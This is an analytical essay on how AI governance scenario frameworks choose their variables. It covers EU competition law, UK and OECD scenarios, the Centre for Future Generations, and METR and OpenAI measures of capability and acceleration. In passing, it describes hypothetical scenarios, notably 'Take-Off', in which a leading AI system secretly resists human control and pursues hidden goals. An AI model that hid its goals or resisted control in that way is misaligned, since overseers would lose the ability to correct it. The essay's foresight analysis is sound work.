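State ownership alone doesn't decide whether EU competition law applies, because state immunity does not protect commercial acts. If a government laboratory sold European businesses access to its AI system, the sale could fall under EU law, but the Commission would probably have no case if the laboratory built the same system for its own country's armed forces. The useful distinction is therefore between selling AI and using it for government.

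Governments can protect a private company even if it has no immunity. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, cited reports in 2026 that the Commission was delaying DMA decisions because it feared retaliation by the Trump administration. If the reports are accurate, the law covered the conduct and the problem was the regulator's independence, which falls under the third test. The Commission still fined Google that July, so any pressure did not stop enforcement entirely.

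The 2023 paper also considers whether the actors compete or cooperate. Researchers have proposed cooperation to make AI safer and to share its benefits more widely, ranging from redistributing "windfall" profits to assistance that would make a race between developers less dangerous. But for companies, cooperation can be illegal. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & antitrust*, examined fourteen forms of cooperation on AI and concluded that several could infringe Article 101.

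If all the leading developers agreed to delay their next systems until they could control them properly, the agreement could be excellent for safety and still look like an agreement to limit output. Article 101 exempts some agreements that benefit consumers, but companies would have to be fairly confident that the exemption applied before taking the risk. If the Commission prohibited the agreement, effective enforceability would be high, because it is measured only against the law's own aims. A government that also cares about safety would need to judge the effect on safety separately.

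### System architecture in the 2022 version

The Verfassungsblog article has a sixth variable that is not in the 2023 paper, the technical structure of a highly capable system. This ranges from a single agent that pursues goals by itself to *Comprehensive AI Services*, a collection of separate services that each do a limited kind of work.

Hua and Belfield expect separate services to be easier to regulate. The services would communicate through defined channels, which a regulator could monitor even without understanding what happened inside each service. The regulator could also split up the company more easily, because each service could become an independent business.

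Both steps are doubtful. A regulator might read every message between services and still not know why they produced a particular result. Services that are separate in the software may share data centres, customer data and engineers, so a split could leave some of the new companies unable to operate. Conversely, a company with a single agent could license a copy of it to a competitor, much as companies do with other software. The framework would probably lose little without this variable, since the possible remedies depend at least as much on how the company is organised.

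### The overall conclusion and control over access to users

Hua and Belfield conclude that enforcement would remain strong in many scenarios, despite difficulties with detection and remedies, but would be significantly weaker in others. Competition law will therefore probably continue to influence how AI develops. However, "many" is a judgement about each variable separately, since nobody evaluated the law in each of the 486 combinations that Convergence Analysis counts. The Verfassungsblog article also gives no rule for weighing one test against another, such as clear jurisdiction against a late remedy.

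The Commission's cases suggest that the framework lacks a variable for who controls access to users. The action against Meta depended on the finding that Meta had, at first sight, been dominant in consumer messaging since at least January 2023, not on how many companies develop AI or how advanced Meta's AI is. Google's duties likewise come from its position in search and phone software. Even in a market with many AI developers, one with an excellent assistant could lose out if the owner of a phone operating system or messaging app kept it out.

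This makes the existing law look stronger for some futures than the framework suggests. The Commission can use familiar evidence about messaging or phones without first defining the market for advanced AI. The same approach would be much less useful if people mostly went directly to an AI company's own app, because that company might become the new route to customers before any gatekeeper duty applied to it.

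None of the 23 services covered by the DMA in April 2026 was a stand-alone AI assistant. Kirkwood (2026) explains in *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* that many respondents to the review wanted new duties for AI and cloud computing. The Commission decided that the law did not need revision and that it would focus on applying the existing duties, with AI as one priority. The Open Markets Institute urged it to reconsider because digital markets, especially AI, were changing quickly. The Commission has to review the law only every three years, according to its *DMA Review*, so a market could change considerably before the next review.

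### Enforcement capacity and the Policy Delphi

Most of Hua and Belfield's variables describe AI and its developers, but their third test concerns the regulator. The 2024 survey by Ojanen and colleagues is relevant to this test, though its questions were mainly about the AI Act, not competition law. It was a *Policy Delphi*, a form of the Delphi method used to identify disagreements and policy options rather than to bring experts to a consensus.

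The researchers invited 203 people. Twenty-two answered the first round, nineteen answered the second, and twelve answered both. In the second round, eighteen experts rated how important six factors were for keeping the AI Act useful as technology changed. The averages below are calculated from the total scores.

| Factor | Average importance (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| Enough resources for the EU's AI Office and national authorities | 4.4 |
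| Updating the rules through secondary legislation | 3.9 |
| A definition of AI that is neutral between technologies | 3.6 |
| An approach based on levels of risk | 3.6 |
| Setting standards with industry | 3.6 |
| Regulatory sandboxes | 3.4 |

Twelve of the eighteen respondents gave resources the highest possible score, whereas the EU usually emphasises neutral wording and sandboxes to keep a law from becoming outdated. One respondent thought courts could already interpret the law flexibly enough to keep up with technology. Others criticised the Commission's weak enforcement of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which suggests that a broadly worded law can still disappoint.

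The ranking is suggestive, but it was easy for experts to favour resources because they rated each factor separately and did not have to say what they would give up for a larger enforcement budget. Only one person from industry answered that round, compared with five policymakers and seven people from non-governmental organisations and think tanks. The researchers acknowledge that this imbalance may have increased the panel's faith in formal regulation, but they think it matters less for the finding on enforcement, since companies also want legal certainty.

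In the first round, 81% of the experts thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments over the next ten years and leave gaps in regulation. This agrees with Hua and Belfield's prediction, but it is an opinion about the same uncertain future, not independent evidence that the prediction is right.

On market power, the panel strongly supported stricter competition rules for gatekeepers and public investment in AI infrastructure. Only 58% agreed that the EU should regulate computing power and other infrastructure directly, just below the 60% that the researchers required for even a low level of consensus. Some respondents doubted that subsidies for European start-ups would reduce concentration, because the start-ups would still depend on the largest cloud companies.

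The Commission's budget and staffing belong among the policies under test rather than the variables, because the EU controls them. The EU can't choose how much pressure Washington applies, so a framework for EU competition law could include that pressure as a variable, to test which enforcement powers would still be usable when it was high.

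## How analysts choose which variables to include

Analysts commonly check four things before including a variable in a framework: whether it is both important and uncertain, whether it bears on the decision, whether it can vary independently of the other variables, and whether the users of the scenarios control it, as the EU controls the Commission's budget.

Analysts have to be strict about which variables they include, because each one multiplies the number of possible futures. Maas's *Advanced AI governance* (2023), a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, mentions a framework by Kilian, Ventura and Bailey that has 14 dimensions with 47 possible conditions between them. If those conditions were spread evenly across the dimensions, there would be about 20 million combinations.

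### Importance and uncertainty

In the Government Office for Science's *Driver Mapping* worksheet, participants place each candidate variable on a chart, with its importance to the policy area on the vertical axis and the certainty of its outcome on the horizontal axis. The scenario variables come from the corner where importance and uncertainty are both high. "Important" needs some definition, or participants will rate their own favourite topics as important. UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, tells its teams to ask whether an outcome would affect large populations or critical systems, and whether it would set off changes elsewhere, for example in politics or the economy.

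Whether people can keep advanced AI systems under control clearly belongs among the variables, because failure could be catastrophic and the outcome is uncertain. The Government Office for Science thinks existing methods might be adequate, but that the problem might also be fundamental.

The Centre for Future Generations included the 2024 US presidential election in its first list of candidate variables for a project that began in August 2024. By December the result was still important but no longer uncertain, so it belonged in every scenario and no longer qualified as a variable. Other candidates lose their uncertainty more gradually. The Centre also considered whether more than a billion people would use AI every week. ChatGPT alone had about 800 million weekly users by October 2025, so that threshold is of little use for distinguishing scenarios.

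Analysts can include a variable even when they confidently expect a particular outcome. The Government Office for Science expects a few companies to go on dominating frontier AI until 2030, yet it treats market concentration as a variable. In one of its scenarios, many companies and countries compete at the frontier. This seems right, because a government that relies on a few American suppliers needs to know what would change if the expectation proved wrong.

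### Relevance to the decision

Analysts can quickly check relevance by setting a candidate variable to each of its extremes and asking whether anyone would act differently. The Centre for Future Generations looked for parameters that could redirect billions in AI investment, reshape international agreements or change the priorities of safety research.

The choice of variables depends on the question that officials started with. The Government Office for Science gives the example of a team deciding whether to study the future of the car, transport or mobility. A team that chooses the car will probably treat trains as irrelevant and miss changes in how people travel.

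Capability passes this test in most AI frameworks, but it failed in one British application. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 scenarios, it assumed AI would be highly capable and so kept only the three scenarios with the most capable AI. It reasoned that the question for health and social care was how the system would deploy advanced AI and get value from it, not whether such AI would exist.

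That choice leaves out two scenarios that are relevant to hospitals. In one, progress slows and organisations give AI limited autonomy, so a hospital could regret having cut staff in anticipation of better systems. In the other, AI is no more capable but criminals use it widely, which matters to any hospital that depends on its computers.

### Causal independence

Two variables are causally independent if neither determines the other. The Centre for Future Generations has one variable for how well developers' safeguards prevent large-scale misuse and another for whether the American lead over China is narrow. These are causally independent, since knowing how well the safeguards work would not help much in predicting how far ahead the leading American developer is.

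The narrow American lead fits less well with a third variable, whether there is a clear front-runner. The Centre defines a front-runner as a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors, and a narrow lead as one of less than a year. If the front-runner is American, the lead over China can't be narrow. The Centre describes the "narrow" lead as at least a year in a later passage, which makes this conflict harder to notice.

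Analysts can't realistically expect variables to be completely independent. For each of its variables, the Government Office for Science lists how the others are likely to change with it. For example, higher capability tends to mean lower security, because safety measures lag behind. But higher capability could either intensify an arms race or frighten governments into cooperating. Analysts can still include a variable that tends to change with another, as long as the less likely combination is possible.

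Analysts' final scenarios can leave out combinations that their variables allow. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), which officials developed in 2023, scores each of five scenarios from 1 to 5 on every variable. The two scenarios with the widest access to AI score 1 and 2 for safety, while the three with the narrowest access score 4, 4 and 5. The correlation between access and safety scores is about −0.94. Officials therefore had no scenario in which a few companies controlled AI and their systems were unsafe. The 2026 set fills this gap with Take-Off, a scenario with restricted access in which the leading system secretly resists human control.

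### Control, and Maas's strategic parameters

The British government can't control the rivalry between the United States and China, so that rivalry passes the control test, but British regulation fails it. The *Driver Mapping* worksheet includes an exercise in which participants map their organisation's influence over each driver, but only if there is time.

The Oxford workshop in Brundage's dissertation used nearly the opposite rule and looked for variables that people could influence, because its participants wanted to find promising subjects for research and action. A variable that nobody could change was of little use to them. Someone testing a policy, by contrast, needs conditions that the policy's owner cannot simply choose.

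Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, has a term that covers both kinds. *Strategic parameters*, in Maas's sense, are the facts about the world that do most to shape the problem of governing advanced AI. There are three types:

- technical parameters, such as how fast AI improves and how hard it is to make systems behave as intended;
- deployment parameters, which concern who is likely to develop advanced AI and how they will use it;
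- governance parameters, which concern how, when and why intervention is likely to work.

Maas defines a *lever* as a tool with which an important actor can change a strategic parameter, the outcome of AI development, or another actor's decisions. One actor's lever can therefore be a fixed fact for another. A developer chooses whether to publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that store what the model has learned. A hospital manager worried about criminals using the model has no say in this and has to prepare for either choice. Likewise, a British official has to take US export controls on AI chips as given.

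A framework that many organisations share can't pass the control test for all of them. One of the Centre for Future Generations' variables is a binding international agreement on AI safety, which must include the United States, China and the EU to count. For an official in Brussels, the agreement is partly a choice, because the EU could prevent it by staying out. That official would do better to treat American and Chinese willingness to sign as the variable, and the EU's signature as one of the policies being tested.

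### From 25 candidates to nine

The Centre for Future Generations says it began with 25 candidate variables, but its published lists contain only 22. It kept nine as core variables. It set aside ten "upstream" variables, which matter mainly because they affect the core ones, and three "downstream" variables, which mainly result from the core ones.

Each core variable is a yes-or-no question with a definition that somebody could check. Four of them are below.

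| Variable | What counts as "yes" |
|---|---|
| Automated AI research and development | AI agents can make the whole process at least three times faster, even if nobody uses them for it. |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download at least one model that took more than 10²⁷ calculations to train. |
| Clear front-runner | One company, government or consortium is at least a year ahead of its competitors. |
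| Multilateral AI safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, adopt binding limits on developing the most powerful or risky models. |

Precise definitions prevent two officials from using the same word for different futures, and they can also serve as signposts, but they go out of date. The threshold for open-weight models is about twice the computing power used to train Grok 3, which the Centre took as the largest training run of 2024. Even in its slowest scenarios, the Centre assumes that the largest runs initially grow by a factor of two and a half each year, so they would pass the threshold in about a year. After that, the variable mostly tracks whether anyone releases an open-weight model above the threshold, and it becomes a worse and worse measure of whether that model is powerful by the standards of the day.

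Under another definition, safeguards are sufficient if they prevent misuse that would cause over a million deaths, over $100 billion in damage or a shift of more than 3% in election outcomes. This definition is precise but hard to apply, because a government would learn that its safeguards were insufficient only after a disaster. Several years without one could mean either that the safeguards work or that nobody capable has tried to get round them.

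The Centre put chip supply upstream because a shortage would slow the growth of AI systems and make automated AI research less likely. Leaving out an upstream cause is safe if it affects the policy only through a core variable. Once a scenario specifies whether AI can automate AI research, an official who cares only about that doesn't need to know whether chips were scarce. An official planning AI for hospitals would still need to know, because a shortage would also raise the price of running the systems. Analysts also couldn't test a subsidy for European chip factories with the nine variables alone, because chip supply isn't one of them.

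The Centre's decision to class discontinuous take-off as upstream is harder to defend. It defines this as a leading developer going from half-automated AI research to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in less than a month. The Centre reasoned that such a take-off would mostly make misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend) more likely. But by definition, the take-off can happen only after AI has taken over much of AI research, so it is also downstream of a core variable.

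A fast take-off would affect more than misalignment. Within a month the developer could gain an unbeatable lead, and no government could negotiate a treaty or finish a safety review in that time. For a regulator, the speed of take-off is arguably the most important thing to know about progress in AI. The Centre's narratives include a group of take-off scenarios, but its variables do not distinguish a take-off of three weeks from one of three years.

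The Centre treated job loss as a downstream outcome rather than a separate variable, arguing that it depends largely on how autonomously AI systems can work. It defines job loss as a rise of at least five percentage points in US unemployment because of AI. But job loss also depends on whether employers use a given system to replace staff or to help them, whether customers insist on dealing with a person, and whether lower prices create enough demand to keep people in work. By contrast, the Government Office for Science, which discusses all of these factors, made job losses a separate variable in 2026.

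### How the British variables changed

| 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|
| Capability | Capability, now including constraints |
| Ownership, access and constraints | Distribution and model access |
| Safety | Security |
| Level and distribution of use | Adoption |
| (part of use) | Labour displacement |
| Geopolitical context | Global cooperation |

The Government Office for Science separated labour displacement from adoption after peer reviewers commented on the first set. With a single variable for use, analysts could not easily describe a future in which almost every company uses AI and few people lose their jobs. Combining the two had also given the 2023 scenario AI Disrupts the Workforce an oddly low score for use, 3 out of 5. Its successor, Transformation Economy, has 5 for adoption, because large job losses would require many companies to adopt AI.

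The benefit is clearest in the contrast between Transformation Economy and a new scenario, Augmented Growth. AI is about equally capable in both. In Augmented Growth, around half of businesses have adopted it, people stay involved in most tasks and real wages rise for the majority. In Transformation Economy, most businesses have adopted it and it replaces large numbers of workers. A retraining programme that would cope in Augmented Growth could be overwhelmed in Transformation Economy. But adoption also differs, so officials can't tell from this pair alone how much of the problem comes from wider use and how much from employers choosing to replace people.

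"Constraints" moved into capability because shortages of computing power, data or better algorithms affect how fast AI improves more directly than they affect who owns it. This makes sense for developing AI but less for everyday use, since a country could have very capable AI and too few chips to run it for everybody. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that computing power and energy may limit widespread use in many futures. In Augmented Growth, a shortage of computing power is one reason people remain involved in most tasks, but the capability score doesn't reflect this limit.

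Security still combines two things, as labour displacement did before it was split. It covers both whether AI systems do what their operators intend and whether malicious people can misuse them. A system that does exactly what its operator intends can still be misused if the operator is a criminal. Open Frontier and Take-Off both score badly on security, at 2 and 1. In Open Frontier the main problem is widespread malicious use, whereas in Take-Off the leading systems resist attempts to bypass their safeguards but have hidden goals. Stricter checks on users would help with malicious use but do almost nothing about hidden goals. The Centre for Future Generations uses separate variables for safeguards against misuse and for alignment.

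Both sets of scenarios leave out British policy so that officials can test it against them. The Government Office for Science calls this approach "policy off", and admits that nobody should expect a British government to do nothing until 2030. Leaving policy out made all five original scenarios difficult, because most of the experts the office consulted thought a good outcome would need government action. The 2026 revision added Augmented Growth partly to restore some balance.

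The separation isn't complete. In the Augmented Growth scenario, allied countries, presumably including Britain, agree on international safety standards. An official who used that scenario to test a British proposal for such standards would be assuming much of the result.

### Governance goals as axes

The OECD chose very different axes for the four scenarios it prepared in 2024. One axis is safety and responsibility, and the other is inclusion and access. The global governance system achieves both in the best scenario and neither in the worst. In the remaining two, it pursues one at the expense of the other.

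The OECD's Global Strategy Group used the scenarios to structure a meeting in October 2024, which concentrated on emerging and developing economies. Participants discussed the future of global AI governance and then the OECD's own role over a day and a half (OECD, 2024). The expert work behind the scenarios was much broader, with an expert group examining more than 100 possible benefits, risks and policy priorities in its first year (OECD, 2025).

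The two axes describe what governments want to achieve, so the grid is poorly suited to stress tests. Suppose the OECD wanted to test a fund that gives poorer countries cheap access to advanced AI. In the high-inclusion scenarios, the fund has succeeded or nobody needs it, and in the others it has failed or nobody has tried it. None of the scenarios shows under what conditions the fund would work. The axes of the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways are outcomes too, but they measure how difficult a government's task will be, not whether it succeeds.

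The grid also fails the control test for its audience, because the governments at the meeting would together have a large influence on which scenario came about. That matters less for a discussion of goals. A minister from a developing country can use the grid to ask whether strict limits on publishing AI models, which might make misuse harder, would leave the country dependent on a few foreign companies. A framework with only technical variables could easily hide this disagreement.

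### Which variables recur and which are missing

The table compares four frameworks. "Upstream" and "downstream" mark candidates that the Centre for Future Generations considered but set aside.

| | Hua and Belfield | Government Office for Science, 2026 | Centre for Future Generations | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Yes | Yes | Useful agents, automated AI research | No |
| Speed of progress | Yes | Part of capability | Partly, through automated AI research | No |
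| Computing power and other inputs | Yes | Part of capability | Upstream | No |
| Number of developers and who leads | Yes | Part of distribution | Front-runner, US lead | Theme in every scenario |
| Open access to models | No | Part of distribution | Yes | Part of inclusion |
| Relations between states or companies | Yes | Yes | US–China rivalry, safety agreement | Theme in every scenario |
| Safety and misuse | No | Yes | Alignment, safeguards | Yes |
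| Adoption | No | Yes | Downstream | No |
| Jobs | No | Yes | Downstream | Theme in every scenario |
| Public trust | No | Part of adoption | Upstream, as public backlash | No |

Every framework except the OECD's includes capability, the number of leading developers and the relations between them as variables. None of the four has public trust as a separate variable, although Maas lists perceptions of AI and trust in its developers among the governance parameters.

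The Centre for Future Generations considered public backlash, but defined it as more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting AI progress shut down completely. Far less opposition could change policy. For example, if most people in one country opposed the use of AI in schools, that might be enough to end a programme there.

British officials gathered public opinion separately, through a small study they commissioned in which members of the public reacted to the five 2023 scenarios. Participants put safety ahead of capability and found the risks easier to picture than the benefits. In the 2026 narratives, opposition to AI is part of the story, with populist parties campaigning against it in one scenario and mass protests in another. But no pair of scenarios keeps the technology the same and changes mainly whether people trust it. The Government Office for Science warns that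 trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, especially if it led to major government intervention, which the scenarios exclude.

The UK Government Office for Science finds that AI adoption keeps increasing in its five scenarios. The scenarios agree partly because officials generally assumed that more capable AI would lead to more use, which weakens the finding. The office accepts that high capability and low adoption could occur together, for instance because of legal or cultural barriers, but none of the five scenarios combines them.

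Other omissions also affect the conclusions. Hua and Belfield have no variable for whether AI systems are safe, so making a dominant company license its best model to a competitor looks like a straightforward remedy. If the model were dangerous, licensing it would give another company access to a dangerous system. Someone who relied only on the Centre for Future Generations' nine variables would learn a lot about treaties and arms races but little about unemployment insurance. The OECD's axes leave out capability, so a government could reach the same view on inclusion whether AI was a helpful office assistant or better than human experts at nearly everything.

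Adding every missing variable would bring back the millions of combinations. Analysts can instead vary one missing factor within an existing scenario, which takes less work. For example, a health official could write a second version of the Augmented Growth scenario in which an AI system's error has killed several patients and many people refuse treatment that involves AI. If a plan for automated diagnosis works only in the original version, the plan depends on public trust.

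## Inputs, speed of development and capability

Hua and Belfield treat key inputs, speed and capability as separate variables, whereas the Government Office for Science combines all three in one variable, capability. Both choices are understandable, because the three affect one another. More computing power tends to make progress faster, and faster progress means more capable systems by any given date. Capable systems can then help with the research that produces their successors. An analyst who sets each variable separately can therefore easily describe a future that contradicts itself.

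### Compute, data and algorithms

Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Data is the text, images and other material a model learns from. Algorithms include the model's design and the training method, and a better algorithm gets the same result from less compute or data.

Scenarios with the same level of capability can have different bottlenecks. The Government Office for Science gives its Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios the lowest capability score, but progress slows for partly different reasons. In Open Frontier, geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains and makes compute scarce. Compute is also scarce in Slow Burn, but existing designs have reached their limits as well, and there is too little good data on many specialised kinds of work. A secure supply of chips could restart progress in Open Frontier but might achieve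 little in Slow Burn until somebody finds a better design.

The Centre for Future Generations starts its compute projections from Grok 3, which took an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations to train. It gives each group of scenarios a yearly growth rate for the largest training run and a factor by which that growth slows over time. The calculation in the last column below assumes that each year's growth is the previous year's multiplied by the slowing factor, and it ignores special events in the narratives, such as an invasion of Taiwan.

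| Scenario group | Initial growth per year | Slowing factor | Largest run in 2027 compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 2.5 times | 0.7 | 5 times |
| Big AI | 3 times | 0.8 | 14 times |
| Diplomacy | 3.25 times | 0.85 | 21 times |
| Arms Race | 3.25 times | 0.875 | 23 times |
| Take-off | 3.5 times | 0.9 | 31 times |

The slowing factors roughly double the gap between the fastest and slowest groups. By 2027, the largest run in Take-off is nearly six times the size of the one in Plateau, but it would be less than three times the size if growth never slowed. The Centre expects growth to slow because of limits on electricity, chip production and data, and because signals take time to travel between processors in very large systems. Investors may also lose interest before developers reach any of these limits, as the Centre assumes in Plateau.

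The Centre warns that two scenarios with training runs of similar size may differ greatly in capability, for example because developers in one have better algorithms or use more of their compute in the later stages of training.

The inputs also depend on one another. Some algorithmic improvements increase efficiency only a little in small training runs but a lot in large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with made-up numbers, in which a design that activates only part of a model at a time is 1.1 times as efficient as the standard one at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A shortage of compute would then also slow algorithmic progress, which makes a scenario with scarce compute and rapid algorithmic progress harder to justify. Davidson thinks the effect is probably small, based on a guess about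 how AI companies measure their algorithmic progress.

Another input is research labour, which AI increasingly supplies. The Centre tracks this with RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of seven machine-learning research tasks on which a score of 1 matches a strong reference solution. The best score in 2024 was 0.75. The Centre's gradual scenarios add roughly 0.05 to 0.1 at each step, and its faster ones add 0.2 to 0.25. The fastest scenario, Take-off, assumed a score of 1.21 for the end of 2025, the same as the median prediction on the forecasting site Metaculus. Analysts who want to test a policy against surprises should set their extreme values well outside the central forecast.

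### Arrival date and takeoff

"Fast progress" can mean that a capability arrives early or that capability changes quickly around the time it arrives. A fast *takeoff* is researchers' term for a rapid rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Early arrival and fast takeoff cause different problems, though people often associate them.

Suppose AI that can do most office work arrives in 2028, after improving steadily every year. The government has little time to prepare, but it can learn from the mistakes of weaker versions. Now suppose that AI changes little until 2034, then goes from a useful assistant to better than any expert within six weeks. The government has had eight years, but it has learned little about what it must regulate. The Government Office for Science sees a similar risk in Slow Burn, where developers who have run into the limits of existing designs look for new ones,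 and a breakthrough could catch institutions off guard in the 2030s.

Two other British scenarios assume different levels of AI capability from 2029. In Transformation Economy, AI can do most tasks that a remote worker could perform. In Take-Off, the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An official who knew only the date could not tell which scenario to prepare for.

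The doubling time, the time a measure of capability takes to double, helps make takeoff precise. If the doubling time stays at three months, there are ten doublings in 30 months. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before, there are only about seven. If each takes 10% less time, the intervals are 3 months, 2.7 months, 2.43 months and so on, and their sum never exceeds 30 months, however many there are. Some limit would eventually stop a real system from doubling, but change could be extremely fast before then.

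After six months, all three cases have had about two doublings. A regulator would have trouble telling the cases apart using early measurements, especially noisy ones.

### Task length

METR's best-known measure of progress is the *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. To measure length, METR times skilled professionals on each task. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve relating task length to the chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

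METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects several misreadings of the measure. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster. Its even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5, with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third. The human times are for people new to the work, and an experienced employee who already knows the company's software would finish many of the tasks sooner.

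The trend depends partly on which tasks METR includes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and remeasured 14 models.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with old results for the earliest models) |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

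METR's new tasks raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered those for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, which made the line between them steeper even though the models had not changed. Progress speeds up after 2023 with both the old and new tasks, which is better evidence of acceleration than either doubling time alone. But an analyst who defined "fast" as doubling in under 100 days would have changed the value from moderate to fast only because METR revised its tasks.

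The human completion times are least certain for the longest tasks. METR had measured them for only five of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The 12-hour figure in the British scenarios is below that limit, but two more years of growth at anything like the recent pace would take it far above.

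METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, in an update whose title includes the phrase "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports continued exponential growth in some capabilities but weaker results on tasks that require judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

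### Acceleration at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined how fast Anthropic was improving its models, including unreleased ones. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

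Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic's progress had become 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4, so the figure for Anthropic alone may be too high for an analyst who wants a value for the whole industry.

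For a scenario, the cause of the acceleration matters more than its exact size. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). If AI is speeding up its own development, doubling times could keep shrinking. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

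*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments by a pseudonymous AI commentator, offers a less dramatic explanation for Anthropic's speedup. Progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length before they answer, and progress at Anthropic did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have got the same one-off benefit later, in which case it would have moved to a higher steady rate and would not be in the early stages of a takeoff.

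Published benchmark scores fit this explanation fairly well, and METR thought that factors other than AI assistance had probably contributed in late 2025. METR also saw internal evidence that outsiders can't check, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Another year of data should help, because a second large acceleration at Anthropic would be hard to explain as the late arrival of reasoning models.

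Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also dates an industry-wide acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, but one of its four measures showed no acceleration. That measure came from a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, conditions that recent training had not focused on. Progress can therefore speed up on the tasks developers train for and continue at its old pace elsewhere.

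### Pretraining loss

A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining, and later learns to follow instructions and solve problems. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the logarithm of *perplexity*, which expresses the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text as a number of equally likely options. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain as someone guessing among four such options.

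In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on its own computer code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before that date and by about 14% a year after it.

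This doesn't mean that AI is improving seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Nearly all the progress came from later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. A government that tracked only loss would have concluded that OpenAI was making almost no progress.

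Timing may also explain part of the recent fall. The commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the earlier rate was unusually low and the new one is unusually high, so neither is a good basis for a scenario that runs to 2030.

METR researchers have proposed another hypothesis for why loss broke from its trend while the capability indices did not. Models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers, which may explain the gap, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

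A measure can also become less informative once people regulate by it. OpenAI's proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) is to use loss as a shared basis for safety standards. Developers would agree on limits and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their systems well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer replied with the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which stresses that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which would make loss a worse guide to capability than it is now.

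### Scales of capability

The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, published in February 2026, describes four courses that progress could take: it stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The OECD bases them on expert opinion and on a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators. The indicators compare AI with human abilities in nine areas:

- language
- social interaction
- problem solving
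- creativity
- critical thinking and awareness of one's own knowledge
- learning and memory
- vision
- handling objects
- robotic intelligence

Each area has five levels, and at the top level AI matches the full range of human ability. An analyst can therefore describe a future in which AI writes as well as people do but still can't reliably load a dishwasher.

The Government Office for Science rates the most capable general-purpose systems with a single score from 1 to 5. At 1, AI can automate many digital tasks but struggles with long, open-ended ones and can't learn continuously once in use. At 5, it outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities, learns from its mistakes and produces breakthrough insights.

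The lowest score still means AI substantially more capable than in mid-2026, because the office chose the ends of the scale to mark the plausible range for 2030. In Slow Burn, which scores 1, AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity. Officials therefore can't use the British set to test what would happen if progress stopped. A hospital that signs a long software contract because the supplier promises the software will soon improve should also consider the OECD's stalled trajectory.

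Scores are also relative to the date of the report, so a 3 in the 2023 scenarios doesn't mean the same thing as a 3 in the 2026 scenarios. Within a report, the steps from 1 to 2 and from 4 to 5 may differ in size. The scores are good for ranking scenarios within one set, but averaging them or comparing them across editions would be a mistake.

### Uneven ability

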